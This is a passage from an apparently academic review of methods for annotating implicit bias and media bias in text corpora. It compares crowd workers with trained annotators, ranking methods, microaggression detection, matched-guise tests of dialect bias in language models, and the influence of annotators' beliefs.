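Researchers can ask annotators to put a text's implied meaning into words, as well as asking whether it is biased. Sap and colleagues did this in *Social Bias Frames*. Their example is the remark that "we shouldn't lower our standards to hire more women", which implies that women are less qualified. They asked crowd workers who found a post potentially offensive to say whether it targeted a group and, if so, to name the group and write two to four short sentences about the stereotype, of the form "women are ...". The corpus contains about 32,000 different implied statements. Workers named exactly the same group 80.2% of the time, with an alpha of 0.50.

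Labels are much easier to check when annotators also write down what they think the text implies. If one annotator writes "landlords bribe politicians" and another writes "the council acted quickly", they clearly understood the sentence about the donations differently, even if both marked it as biased. Written implications can also expose readings that go too far. In the corpus of ElSherief and colleagues, a tweet predicts that white people will soon not be a majority anywhere, and an annotator wrote that it implies "minorities want to take over the world". Some people who post this do mean that, but the tweet asserts much less, and a label alone would not have shown how much the annotator had read into it.

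The order of the questions limits how much this design can reveal. In *Social Bias Frames*, workers saw the question about stereotypes only if they had already called the post potentially offensive. Somebody who missed the implication would answer "no" and never see the question that might have made them think of it. Sap and colleagues reduced this risk by allowing "maybe" as an answer and by asking whether a post could be offensive "to anyone", since earlier work had found that this wording catches more cases. ElSherief and colleagues, by contrast, told annotators that each tweet had been classified as implicit hate before asking what it implied, and gave them sentence openings such as "Immigrants take". Annotators who are told that a tweet has a hidden meaning will probably find one, and the openings may steer them towards the best-known stereotypes.

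Neither team tested whether writing implications down changes the labels. An alternative would be to ask every annotator first what a text suggests about the people in it, allowing "nothing" as an answer, and then whether the text is biased. This would take longer, since annotators would have to think about thousands of harmless texts. It might also make them suspicious of everything, so the texts would need to include plenty that imply nothing.

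### Giving implied bias its own level

In *Toxicity of the Commons*, Arnett, Jones and colleagues (2024) addressed the influence of offensive words more directly, by telling annotators to disregard slurs altogether. The researchers were filtering old books and newspapers, in which words that are now offensive appear in harmless contexts. Annotators scored each kind of bias, such as racial or religious bias, from 0 to 3. Level 1 was for texts that imply a biased belief, level 2 for texts that state one clearly, and level 3 for texts that openly promote hatred.

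The scale lets annotators record implied bias, but ranks it as the mildest kind. A subtle passage that makes a whole people look dangerous would score lower than a blunt but trivial insult, so the scale confuses how openly a text expresses bias with how harmful it is. Asking about openness and harm separately would avoid this. It is also unclear how well annotators can follow the instruction to ignore slurs, because people labelled only 15 texts in this project and a language model labelled the other two million.

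Training can focus on implied bias too. For *ImpliHateVid* (2025), a collection of videos with implicit hate, four computer science students practised on 50 videos that experts had labelled, then discussed their mistakes with the researchers. This teaches annotators to see what the experts see, so practice won't help them notice a kind of implication that the experts overlook.

### Ranking texts against each other

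A yes-or-no label forces annotators to decide where bias begins, and faint, implied bias often falls close to that line. Best-worst scaling avoids the decision. Annotators see a small set of texts, usually four, and choose the most and the least biased. After many such choices, each text gets a score:

score = share of times chosen as most biased − share of times chosen as least biased

In best-worst scaling, if a text appears in eight sets and annotators choose it as most biased in four and least biased in one, it scores 4/8 − 1/8 = 0.375 on a scale from −1 to 1. The method's good reputation comes partly from *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales* (2017), an experiment on how positive or negative 3,207 terms are. Comparisons gave more reliable results than a nine-point scale.

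*The Viability of Best-worst Scaling and Categorical Data Label Annotation Tasks* (Glenn, Jacobs and colleagues, 2022) tests both methods on messages in which employees praise their co-workers. Such praise can carry bias, as in "You're a great engineer for a woman!" Four trained linguists first sorted 227 sentences into six categories of workplace bias or none, with an average Fleiss's kappa of 0.32. They then ranked the 107 sentences in which at least one of them had found bias. To measure the reliability of the rankings, the researchers repeatedly split the judgements into two random halves and compared the scores from each half, finding an average correlation of 0.84.

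The 0.32 is a kappa for individual annotators' choices of category, while the 0.84 is the reliability of scores that combine many judgements on a single, vaguer question, so the difference can't be credited to ranking alone. A fairer comparison counts how many of the four annotators found any bias in each sentence. This count correlated with the ranking scores at 0.72, so Glenn and colleagues argue that dataset makers can get much of the benefit of ranking by keeping all the ordinary labels instead of merging them.

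Ranking had other drawbacks. It took each annotator about three and a half hours, compared with 45 minutes for ordinary labels on the same sentences. It also works badly when bias is rare. In a larger set of 4,224 sentences from messages, only 452 contained perceived bias, so most groups of four would contain none, and annotators would still have to pick the most biased sentence. Even among the 107 preselected sentences, ranking pushed judgements towards bias, with 11% receiving the lowest possible score, compared with 33% under ordinary labelling. And because a score depends on the other texts in the collection, anyone who adds texts later has to repeat the comparisons.

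For implicit bias, the preselection matters most. A sentence whose bias all four linguists overlooked never reached the ranking stage, so the study can't show whether a direct comparison would have revealed it. Ranking seems useful for measuring how strong a known bias is, but there is little evidence that it helps people find bias.

### Finding microaggressions through people's reactions

Microaggressions are everyday remarks that convey prejudice against a marginalised group, often without the speaker intending it. "But where are you from, originally?" can be one, because it suggests that the person doesn't belong. In *Finding Microaggressions in the Wild* (Breitfeller, Ahn and colleagues, 2019), three annotators who knew the research on microaggressions sorted 200 accounts from a website where people report such experiences. They used four themes: stereotypes, institutional bias, denial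 of a group's experiences, and treating people as outsiders. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss's kappa, was 0.46 overall and between 0.42 and 0.51 for each theme.

This is weaker evidence for reliable annotation than Breitfeller and colleagues suggest in their reply to critics who call the concept of microaggressions too subjective. Every account came from somebody who had already identified the remark as a microaggression, and the website asked contributors to describe the context and how they had felt. The annotators therefore had to decide what type of microaggression each account described, with the victim's explanation to help them, rather than notice one in an ordinary conversation.

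To find microaggressions in ordinary conversations, the researchers asked crowd workers to rate how offensive remarks were, rather than to identify microaggressions directly, which they doubted untrained workers could do reliably. They expected the people affected by such remarks to find them more offensive than others do. Workers gave their gender, imagined that they had written a Reddit post, and rated the offensiveness of a reply to it on a seven-point scale. As predicted, the gap between the ratings of women and non-binary people and those of men was wider for known sexist microaggressions than for openly offensive posts, which presumably offend almost everybody.

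The researchers then trained classifiers to look for more posts of this kind, had workers rate the 2,000 most promising ones, and inspected the 120 with the widest gap between men's and women's ratings. They found 13 microaggressions (10.8%), compared with 6 in a random sample of 200 posts (3%). This improved on random sampling, but most of the selected posts were not microaggressions. A classifier trained to predict offensiveness contributed 7 of the 13, one more than the classifier trained on the gender gap. One reason is that men found some of the sexist microaggressions more offensive than women did, which the theory doesn't predict.

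Even so, the design has the advantage that workers report how they would feel, which they know, instead of applying a concept they may not understand. The researchers still had to read the selected posts and decide which were microaggressions, so the result also depended on their own perception. *Linguistically Differentiating Acts and Recalls of Racial Microaggressions on Social Media* (Gunturi, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) separated posts that commit a racial microaggression from posts in which Black users recall one, and included the affected group in this last step by having Black participants verify the labels.

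Victims' reports give a selective sample of implicit bias. Among the sexist microaggressions in the study, 53% of those from the website involved a stereotype, compared with 3% of those found on Reddit. The Reddit figure is based on only 19 posts, many of them from forums where men mostly talk to each other. Breitfeller and colleagues suggest that people remember and report the most extreme remarks. Victims also can't report what others write about them in places they never visit.

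### Measuring bias that nobody has to notice

Unlike all these designs, a matched comparison doesn't depend on somebody perceiving bias in a text. Researchers take two texts that differ in only one respect, collect judgements about each, and look for a systematic difference between the judgements. Linguists have long used this method, known as the matched guise technique, to study attitudes to accents and dialects. They play recordings in two varieties of a language and ask listeners to rate the speakers, rather than asking listeners whether they are prejudiced.

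Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, applied the technique to 12 language models. They used 2,019 tweets in African American English, each paired with a version in standard American English. One tweet begins "I be so happy when I wake up", and its counterpart begins "I am so happy when I wake up". The researchers inserted each version into a sentence such as "a person who says ... tends to be" and recorded how likely the model was to continue with a particular adjective. For each adjective, they compared the two probabilities across the whole collection. In its simplest form, the measure is:

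association = average of log (probability after the African American version / probability after the standard version)

If a model gives "lazy" a probability of 2% after the first version and 1% after the second, the ratio is 2 and its natural logarithm is about 0.69. Equal probabilities give 0, and a negative value means the model links the adjective with standard English.

The models associated African American English with adjectives such as "lazy", "stupid" and "dirty". These associations were more negative than any recorded in experiments with Americans since the 1930s. Yet when the researchers asked the models about African Americans directly, their answers were much more favourable, and those from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were entirely positive. Dialect also affected the models' decisions. In invented trials where the defendant's tweet was the only evidence, the models convicted 68.7% of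 speakers of African American English and 62.1% of speakers of standard English. Tests with Appalachian English and with garbled text suggested that a general bias against non-standard writing couldn't explain the results.

Companies train models on human feedback by having people label which answers they prefer and making those kinds of answer more likely. In one experiment, Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3, which had no such training, with its successor GPT-3.5, which did. The table shows how favourable the models' strongest stereotypes were, on a scale from −2 to 2.

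| How the researchers elicited the stereotype | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Asking about African Americans | 0.22 | 1.05 |
| Using dialect alone | −1.15 | −1.03 |

The open stereotypes improved greatly, while the small change in the covert ones could be due to chance. Hofmann and colleagues argue that people generally know about open racism and take steps to remove it, but are less aware of the covert kind. They also argue that common feedback datasets contain no examples that would teach a model to treat both dialects equally. This second problem is one of design, because a person who is alert to racism but judges one answer at a time could still miss bias that appears only when someone compares the answers given to speakers of different dialects.

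Later studies have found the same prejudice in newer models and other settings. Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, tested ten models on judgements related to housing. All ten linked African American English and Nigerian Pidgin with more negative adjectives than standard American English, and Nigerian Pidgin fared worst overall. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites evidence that the bias enters at several stages. Automatic filters for quality and toxicity disproportionately remove African American English from training data, and reward models, which learn from human preferences to score a model's answers, often give it lower scores.

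*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon et al., 2026) used the same 2,019 pairs of tweets to test whether models show more bias when they rate both versions together. Three models, none of them the latest at the time, rated the tweets for 12 traits, such as intelligence and rudeness. When they rated each tweet separately, they favoured standard English on almost every trait. The differences mostly grew when the models saw both versions together, by an average of 52% for DeepSeek-V3. One of the three models was a version of Llama, and other versions didn't show this increase consistently. Ranking job applicants also involves comparison, so tests that present one text at a time may underestimate the harm.

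Kondapally and colleagues also report that naming the dialect often made the bias worse, which they present as contradicting Hofmann and colleagues. The results conflict less than that suggests, because the two studies gave the models different tasks. Hofmann and colleagues asked the models about African Americans as a group, without any tweet, whereas Kondapally and colleagues told the models which dialect a tweet was in and had them rate the tweet. A model may have learned to describe a group favourably and still rate a particular person's writing harshly. When the models rated tweets separately, naming the dialect reduced the bias in two of the three models.

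Matched comparisons still rely partly on human judgement. Crowd workers wrote the standard English versions of the tweets, and if they also made them tidier or more formal, that could explain part of the measured difference. Hofmann and colleagues therefore repeated their tests with unrelated tweets in each dialect and got broadly consistent results.

The larger limitation for corpus makers is that a comparison shows bias in how somebody treats two kinds of text, not in either text. Neither tweet about bad dreams is biased, so annotators have nothing to label. But corpus makers can still compare how the same outlet covers similar events, which would reveal the newspaper that mostly mentions landlords' donations. They can also test their annotators by showing half of them the sentence about the landlords and the other half the same sentence with a tenants' union as the donor. If far more people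 call the first version slanted, the labels depend on who gave the money as well as on how the sentence presents it.

### Perception or design

The evidence suggests that the tendency towards explicit bias comes mainly from the task, not the annotators. Crowd workers labelled thousands of tweets as implicit hate once they had a form explaining what to look for, and trained annotators with a thorough codebook agreed on implicit hate more than on explicit hate. BASIL's annotators, whose instructions named informational bias, marked far more of it than lexical bias. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that people can see only loaded words. However, none of these studies gave comparable groups of annotators the same texts with and without a task that draws attention to implied meaning, so nobody can say exactly how much of the tendency comes from the task.

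Part of the problem is still that annotators have trouble perceiving implicit bias. The Persian annotators had a guideline that emphasised implicit hate and still agreed less on where it was, and the assistants who sorted the hate groups' tweets had trouble with irony even after seven rounds of practice. Better instructions probably won't solve this, because annotators can't recognise coded language they have never seen or be certain what a sarcastic stranger meant. Even a perfectly perceptive annotator would miss bias that exists only across many texts, so to find it dataset makers need to compare texts instead of labelling each one.

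Low agreement also doesn't show which annotator is right. If one person sees an insinuation and two don't, that person may know something the others don't, or may be reading too much into the text. Corpus makers could learn more from a small experiment. They would randomly divide annotators into two groups, asking one only whether each text is biased and the other to write down what the text suggests about the people in it before judging. People who know the subject would then review the texts on which the groups differ, along with a random sample of those both groups called unbiased. The random sample matters most because it could reveal bias that both groups missed.

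## Choosing between crowd workers and trained annotators

News-bias corpora usually rely on either many crowd workers hired for a few minutes each or a handful of people trained for weeks. MBIC had crowd workers label 1,700 news sentences, and BABE later had trained annotators label the same sentences, so the two groups' labels can be compared directly.

### The same sentences labelled twice

For *MBIC*, Spinde, Rudnitckaia and colleagues (2021) recruited 784 US crowd workers on Mechanical Turk. They knew that experts often produce better labels, but they wanted to learn how a broader public perceives bias. They picked the sentences by hand from about 1,000 articles in eight US outlets, mostly choosing likely examples of bias by word choice and adding a smaller number of neutral sentences. Each worker read 20 sentences without their articles, and ten workers read each sentence. The workers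 highlighted any words that induced bias, labelled the sentence as biased or impartial, and said whether it was opinionated, factual or mixed. Workers who got a control question wrong had to reread the instructions.

To keep workers attentive, the makers paid a small bonus for every highlighted word that at least one other worker had highlighted, and deducted a small penalty for every word that nobody else had. This rewards workers for guessing what others will notice. If the bonus and penalty are equal, and each of the other nine workers has a 5% chance of highlighting a subtle word, the chance that at least one of them does is only 37%, so a worker who highlights it loses money on average. If each has a 20% chance, the chance that at least one does is 87%, and the worker gains money on average. The worker breaks even when each has about a 7% chance. The scheme discourages workers from marking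 words that few people notice and encourages them to mark anything fairly conspicuous, even if they don't find it biased.

Crowd workers seem to overlook some subtly biased words and mark some that are only negative. In *Automated identification of bias inducing words in news articles*, Spinde, Rudnitckaia and colleagues (2021) describe a sentence that calls a man "totally cray-cray", in which most workers marked "cray-cray" and overlooked "totally". In another sentence, workers marked "neo-Nazis", although the instructions explained that a very negative word isn't necessarily biased. They did catch some words that are loaded only in context, such as "Chinese" in "Chinese coronavirus relief package".

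For BABE, Spinde and colleagues had eight master's students label the same sentences. The students came from data science, computer science, psychology and intercultural communication. During each student's first three weeks, the group met weekly to discuss its labels, which everyone submitted beforehand so that they couldn't influence each other. The researchers revised the guideline several times in response to these discussions. They discarded all the labels of one annotator who couldn't explain them well enough. The students were told to be careful rather than fast, and they labelled about 40 sentences an hour and earned €15 an hour.

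| | MBIC (crowd workers) | BABE (trained students) |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators per sentence | 10 | 8 |
| Agreement on bias | 0.21 | 0.39 |
| Agreement on opinionated, factual or mixed | 0.26 | 0.46 |
| Sentences labelled biased | 59.88% | 43.88% |
| Sentences labelled non-biased | 31.35% | 47.05% |
| Sentences without a majority | 8.76% | 9.05% |
| Words labelled biased | 3,283 | 1,530 |

(The 0.21 is Fleiss's kappa in the paper on MBIC and Krippendorff's alpha in the one on BABE, but the two are nearly identical with this many labels. The paper on MBIC also counts only 3,018 biased words, apparently because it left part of the text out of the count.)

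If annotators used both labels equally often, an alpha of 0.21 would mean that two annotators agree on about 60% of the sentences, and 0.39 that they agree on about 70%. The improvement is clear, but an alpha of 0.39 is still far below the usual minimum of 0.667. A stricter threshold doesn't explain the drop in the number of biased words, because a word needed votes from four of ten workers in MBIC and three of eight students in BABE.

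### Whether the trained labels are better

Spinde and colleagues conclude that trained annotators produce better labels, and other researchers have accepted this. *A Domain-adaptive Pre-training Approach for Language Bias Detection in News* (2022) trains and tests its classifiers only on BABE, on the grounds that no other corpus has similar quality, and cites BABE's alpha. But alpha measures only how much the students agreed with each other, and their training could have produced that agreement without making the labels more valid. Handing in labels before a meeting stops annotators from copying each other that week, but they can still apply what the group decided the week before. If the group decided that "claimed" is a neutral verb, all eight would leave it unmarked from then on, and alpha would rise whether or not the decision was right. Removing the annotator who couldn't justify their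 labels probably raised alpha too, whether or not that person had been careless.

The students were also a narrow group. All were in the top fifth of their programmes by grade, whereas MBIC's workers varied widely in age and education and all lived in the country the news was about. People with similar backgrounds may overlook the same loaded words. Spinde and colleagues acknowledge that they can't guarantee an expert's neutrality, and assume that experts can set their politics aside "to a substantial extent". Some later projects have tried to vary the group. *Read Between the Lines* (2025), a corpus of political news from Bangladesh, used graduate students from three academic backgrounds, but mixing subjects doesn't add older or less educated annotators.

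Labelling fewer sentences as biased may not be an improvement. The makers chose the sentences so that most would be biased, and the crowd's 59.88% fits that aim better than the students' 43.88%. This is weak evidence, since the makers could have misjudged the sentences. The two groups were also paid differently. The students earned an hourly wage, while the crowd workers could earn extra by marking conspicuous words, so the bonus may explain some of the drop from 3,283 marked words to 1,530.

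MBIC's makers wanted to know what the public perceives as biased, whereas BABE's makers wanted trained readers to apply a definition. If members of the public disagree with each other, a low alpha in MBIC is an accurate result. Both cover only word choice, so neither shows whether training helps people notice a missing fact.

There are good replies to these doubts. The training taught students to distinguish biased wording from language that is only polarising, which MBIC's workers failed to do with "neo-Nazis". Having to justify a label should also weed out careless answers and labels that express only dislike of the subject.

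BABE's labels are also more internally consistent. The crowd labelled about 1,018 sentences as biased, so if all 3,283 biased words were in those sentences, they would average 3.2 per sentence. The reported average is 2.40, so many of the words were in sentences the crowd didn't label as biased. For BABE, the same calculation gives 2.05, close to the reported 1.95. Part of the mismatch arises because a word needs fewer votes than a sentence to be labelled as biased, but that was true of both corpora.

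Classifier scores don't settle the choice between crowd workers and trained annotators, although researchers sometimes cite F1 scores of 0.43 for MBIC and 0.804 for BABE as if they did. An older kind of classifier scored 0.43 at finding individual biased words, while a neural network scored 0.804 at classifying whole sentences. When Spinde and colleagues ran the older kind on BABE's labels for MBIC's 1,700 sentences, it scored 0.511, even though classifying sentences was an easier task. A fair test would train the same kind of classifier on each set of labels and score both versions against labels from a third group.

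In *News Ninja* (Hinterreiter, Spinde and colleagues, 2024), three researchers with more than a year's experience of media bias relabelled 370 of BABE's sentences and agreed with its labels on 83.47%. One sentence they labelled differently, which BABE counts as unbiased, says that a "hipster CEO" is absolved of any responsibility to uphold good cultural order. The overall agreement is fairly reassuring, but the researchers came from the same university network as BABE's makers and presumably shared their idea of bias. Comparing MBIC's labels with those of the same three researchers would have directly tested whether training helped.

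### Platforms and experience

Before building BABE, Spinde and colleagues tested whether workers on Prolific would agree with one another more than those on Mechanical Turk. They expected so because Mechanical Turk workers tend to be more familiar with such tasks, can discuss them on message boards and, in an earlier study, cheated more often. They had Prolific workers label 100 sentences from MBIC and compared the results with the existing Mechanical Turk labels for those sentences. Alpha was 0.144 on Prolific and 0.101 on Mechanical Turk.

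The Mechanical Turk baseline is 0.101 rather than 0.21 because it covers only 100 of the 1,700 sentences. The researchers call this sample representative, but using it changed the Mechanical Turk figure by 0.11, more than twice the 0.04 difference between the platforms. A difference that small on so few sentences is little reason to prefer Prolific.

The same study reports an alpha of 0.419 for two trained annotators and presents this as an improvement on the 0.144 from Prolific. But the two labelled all 1,700 sentences, so the proper comparison is with 0.21. The trained annotators' alpha is still much higher, but by about 0.2 rather than almost 0.3.

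Agreement in older news corpora was mostly lower. It was slightly below chance in the corpus by Färber and colleagues and averaged about zero in the one by Lim and colleagues. The paper on MBIC also cites an alpha of 0.124 from work by Hube and Fetahu on biased words. These projects used different texts, questions and instructions as well as different annotators, so the low agreement can't be blamed on crowd workers alone.

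Even experienced annotators disagree a good deal. For an experiment in *Visual Indicators to Increase the Detection of Linguistic Media Bias* (Hinterreiter, Bahß and colleagues, 2026), three researchers who had labelled media bias before marked the biased words in 15 short news statements. Their agreement (alpha) was 0.47. All three marked 119 of the words, and two of the three marked another 97. The two most experienced reached an alpha of 0.61, which Hinterreiter and colleagues take as a sign that experience improves agreement. That is plausible, but three annotators form only three pairs, and these two may simply have thought alike.

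Some small teams report higher agreement. In *Bridging Human and Model Perspectives* (2025), three researchers labelled news about Israel and the Palestinians and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.65 to 0.68. They met every week to settle doubtful cases, which would have made their later labels more similar. Their question was also easier, since they mainly had to say whom a text was biased against. In the 2026 experiment with three definitions per category, untrained crowd workers reached 0.56 on political bias but only 0.17 on linguistic bias, so changing the question can affect agreement as much as changing the annotators.

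Annotators can also be required to agree before they start work. The nine annotators of *Fine-grained Narrative Classification in Biased News Articles* (2025) began the final labelling only once they agreed consistently in training. This is a sensible way to check whether people have understood a guideline, but it means the agreement reported afterwards comes from a group that had already been required to agree.

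### Twenty minutes of training

After MBIC, Spinde concluded in *An Interdisciplinary Approach for the Automated Detection and Visualization of Media Bias in News Articles* (2021) that crowd workers struggle with the concept of media bias even with detailed instructions. This may be because they had no practice. *News Ninja* tests this with a game. A tutorial explains biased wording with interactive examples, and players then label sentences from BABE and immediately see which answers match its labels. Finally, they label sentences without immediate feedback. In the study, 100 US workers from Prolific spent about 21 minutes on the tutorial and 30 sentences.

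The players' alpha was 0.44 on the BABE sentences, higher than that of BABE's own annotators, and 0.399 on 150 new sentences. A short game therefore produced as much agreement as weeks of meetings. Hinterreiter and colleagues also compared the players' majority labels with those of the three experienced researchers. When the players called a sentence biased, the researchers agreed 95.5% of the time, but the players found only 69.2% of the sentences that the researchers considered biased. The sentences they missed typically contained just one or two loaded words. One reported that a man "claimed" he was only helping to illuminate an election, using a verb that implies doubt and that Wikipedia's editors remove.

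The players agreed with each other at least as well as BABE's students did, but they still missed almost a third of the biased sentences. Anyone who had looked only at alpha would have thought the players' labels were as good as BABE's. The experienced researchers matched BABE's labels only about four percentage points more often than the players did (83.47% against 79.13%), but the players had an advantage because the game had been correcting them with BABE's labels.

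The 2026 experiment supports the same conclusion. After a brief explanation of biased language, 214 people from Prolific marked the biased words in six statements about abortion. About 76% of the words they marked matched the researchers' standard, but they found only 32% of the words in that standard. Statements rated as more emotional also tended to be rated as more biased (correlation 0.71), so participants may have looked for emotion and missed less emotional kinds of bias.

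One group in that experiment first read nine statements on a different topic, with the biased phrases highlighted. Its members later found 37% of the biased words without help, compared with 25% in the group that had seen no highlights, and slightly fewer of their marks were wrong. Each group had only about 30 people, so the true effect could be much smaller, but highlighted examples seem to help.

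In both studies, people with little training marked less bias than experienced researchers did, whereas MBIC's workers marked more than BABE's students. MBIC's bonus for shared words may be one reason for the difference. Because the direction of the difference varies, a corpus maker cannot assume that crowds always exaggerate bias or that raising or lowering a threshold would correct their labels.

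Higher agreement can also come from showing people an answer first. *NewsUnfold* (2024) is a news-reading website where a classifier highlights sentences as biased or not, and readers say whether they agree. Its labels have an alpha of 0.504, higher than BABE's. Readers who see the same suggestion before answering are likely to give more similar answers, even if the suggestion is wrong.

| Study | Annotators | What they labelled | Agreement |
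|---|---|---|---|
| Färber and colleagues | Crowd workers | Sentences | −0.05 |
| MBIC | Crowd workers | Sentences | 0.21 |
| BABE, all 3,700 sentences | Five trained students | Sentences | 0.40 |
| *News Ninja*, new sentences | Crowd workers after a short game | Sentences | 0.40 |
| *Visual Indicators* | Three experienced researchers | Words | 0.47 |
| *NewsUnfold* | Readers shown a classifier's answer | Sentences | 0.50 |
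| *Bridging Human and Model Perspectives* | Three researchers with weekly meetings | Target of the bias | 0.65–0.68 |

### Activists, lawyers and crowd workers

Research on hate speech has also used experts whose knowledge of the subject comes from outside the labelling project. Zeerak Waseem's *Are You a Racist or Am I Seeing Things?* (2016) compared feminist and anti-racist activists with crowd workers as annotators of tweets. The crowd workers were more likely than the activists to label a tweet as hate speech, and classifiers trained on the activists' labels performed better. As with BABE, better performance doesn't prove that the labels were more accurate. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* cites a finding that experts and crowd workers are prone to similar biases when they label hate speech.

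Hettiachchi, Holcombe-James and colleagues (2023), in *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations*, looked for traits that predict whether a worker will agree with experts. They collected 140 tweets addressed to seven public figures. Two of the researchers labelled the tweets for hate speech against women, and a third, who specialises in anti-discrimination and media law, settled disagreements. The three researchers labelled 50 tweets as hateful. Then 109 Mechanical Turk workers each labelled 30 tweets, the first 15 as hateful or not and the other 15 by type of hate speech. The workers also filled in questionnaires about their personality and attitudes.

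The table shows how strongly some of the workers' traits correlated with their agreement with the experts and with the share of tweets they called hateful. "Moral integrity" here means wanting one's actions to match one's principles. Benevolent sexism combines the belief that women need protection with a high regard for stereotypically feminine qualities.

| Trait | Agreement with experts | Share called hateful |
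|---|---|---|
| Moral integrity | −0.61 | 0.57 |
| Benevolent sexism | −0.47 | 0.48 |
| Agreeableness | 0.46 | −0.44 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.35 | −0.43 |
| Hostile sexism | −0.17 | 0.13 |

Left-leaning workers also agreed with the experts more than others did, while gender made no detectable difference to agreement.

Surprisingly, people with more moral integrity did worse. Hettiachchi and colleagues suggest that matching the experts required workers to suppress their own values, which people of principle find harder. But the two columns are nearly mirror images, so a simpler explanation may be that the traits predict how readily people call something hateful rather than how well they recognise it. The experts judged most of the tweets not hateful, so anyone who used the label freely was likely to disagree with them often.

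The workers' overall results support this reading. By the published counts, they matched the experts on 64.3% of the yes-or-no labels, and they would have matched 63.6% by calling every tweet harmless. Choosing workers who agree with experts on such a set could therefore favor people who are reluctant to call a tweet harmful, and they would presumably miss more of the implied cases.

Hettiachchi and colleagues also interviewed nine other workers while they labelled tweets. All nine worked mainly for the money, and several feared that a client would reject their work and refuse to pay. One called being subjective "a big no-no" for this reason. Most put the instructions before their own opinions, and one described writing notes on what the instructions said. Several scanned for words that stood out. Workers in the main study spent about 15 seconds on each tweet, while BABE's students took about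 90 seconds per sentence.

These habits matter to anyone who hires a crowd to learn what the public thinks, though nine interviews can't show how common they are. A worker who fears having work rejected will try to guess the answer the client wants. MBIC's workers were even paid a bonus for matching others. A client who wants people's own views should promise to pay them whatever they answer. Participants in the 2026 experiment were given this promise when they were asked whether their answers were usable.

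### Matching annotators to the purpose

*On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2023) links the choice of annotators to the type of guideline. Almost anyone can apply strict prescriptive guidelines, as Röttger and colleagues' untrained workers did, while descriptive guidelines may require a diverse group or people who share the experience of those targeted. Strict rules are harder to write for bias in news, where dataset makers have rarely settled the difficult cases in advance. BABE's meetings were partly a way to find those cases.

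Crowd workers are the right choice for studying what the public notices, provided that they are numerous and varied enough to represent the public and aren't paid more for agreeing with each other. Trained annotators suit a tool that has to apply one definition consistently, and tasks that take practice, such as sorting implicit hate into types. Recognising a group's coded language may require people who know it from experience, however carefully other annotators are trained.

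Using crowd workers saves less money than it seems. BABE's student annotators earned €15 for 40 sentences, or about 38 euro cents per label, not much more than the 32 US cents that Färber and colleagues paid per crowd label. BABE cost about €10,000 in total, probably not counting the researchers' own time for meetings and revisions. Labels from *News Ninja*'s players were much cheaper, at roughly 7 pence each including the tutorial, but somebody had to build the game and supply the labels used to teach the players.

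Makers can also make up for lower agreement by hiring more people. A standard formula estimates the reliability of an average of several annotators' labels:

reliability of the average = n × alpha / (1 + (n − 1) × alpha)

Here n is the number of annotators per text. The formula gives 0.77 for BABE's five students, whose alpha was 0.40, and 0.73 for MBIC's ten workers, whose alpha was 0.21, so the merged labels are much closer in reliability than the individual ones. Matching the five students would take about 13 workers per sentence, which would cost $4.16 at Färber and colleagues' price, against about €1.90 for the students. But the formula assumes that annotators make independent mistakes, so extra workers wouldn't help if they all overlook a word like "claimed".

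To check for shared mistakes, dataset makers can train two small groups with the same written guideline, keep them apart, and have both label the same sample of texts. If annotators agree within each group but the two groups differ, the agreement came from their discussions and not from the guideline. Having crowd workers label the sample too would show where ordinary readers see bias that both trained groups have learned to ignore.

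## Accounting for annotators' identities and beliefs

Two groups of annotators trained separately can still make the same mistakes if both hold similar beliefs. Anyone who recruits annotators therefore needs to know how much beliefs and backgrounds matter. Researchers have studied this mostly with offensive and hateful posts. They have found clear differences in how groups label these posts, but also that a person's age, race or gender poorly predicts how that person will label a text.

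### Who sees racism in a post

*Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) reports two studies run in the United States. In the first, 641 crowd workers rated how offensive and how racist they found 15 posts. Five posts were anti-Black, five were in African American English, and five contained swear words that didn't refer to any group. The workers also answered questions about their attitudes. The scale for racist beliefs, for example, measured whether they denied racial inequality or resented minorities. The table shows how each attitude correlated with the workers' average ratings of the anti-Black posts.

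| Worker's attitude | Rated offensive | Rated racist |
|---|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | −0.51 | −0.57 |
| Support for free offensive speech | −0.39 | −0.47 |
| Political conservatism | −0.37 | −0.44 |
| Traditionalism | −0.21 | −0.24 |
| Belief in one correct English | −0.15 | −0.17 |
| Empathy | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Altruism | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| Belief that hate speech does harm | 0.45 | 0.53 |

A correlation of −0.57 means that racist beliefs account for about a third of the variation in workers' average racism ratings (0.57² ≈ 0.33). Race mattered much less. Black workers found the posts slightly more offensive than white workers did (3.85 against 3.59 out of 5), but the two groups did not differ significantly in how racist they considered the posts. Only about 83 of the workers were Black, so the study could have missed a small difference. Women gave somewhat higher ratings than men for both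 offensiveness and racism.

None of the anti-Black posts contained a slur or a swear word. One writer asked why there is no white history month, and another played down racism against Black people because Italians had once suffered the same. Somebody who thinks that people exaggerate racism will probably agree with the second post, and so is unlikely to call it racist. The correlation may be so high partly because the posts express the beliefs that the scale measures. It might be lower for slurs, which people of most political views recognise as racist. This complicates the collection of labels for implicit bias, because annotators who share an implied prejudice may be the ones who miss it.

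The second study was closer to an ordinary labelling project. In it, 173 people rated 571 posts from existing corpora, and each post was rated by two white conservatives, two white liberals and two Black people. Racist beliefs again went with lower ratings of anti-Black posts, but the coefficients were only −0.13 for offensiveness and −0.19 for racism, and conservatism was not among the significant results. These coefficients come from a different kind of model and aren't directly comparable with the correlations. The link should also be weaker here because the researchers measured each attitude with a single question and analysed ratings of single posts, which are noisier than averages over five. Still, the −0.57 figure is based on five hand-picked posts, and the effect in a typical corpus is probably smaller.

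Conservatives were stricter than liberals about some kinds of text. In the second study they rated posts in African American English as both more offensive and more racist than liberals did, and in the first they found swearing more offensive (a correlation of 0.17). Because the direction of the difference depends on the text, corpus makers can't correct for politics by treating some annotators as strict and others as lenient. Averaging over all the posts would hide part of the effect. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, White and Black workers didn't differ detectably in how they rated the dialect.

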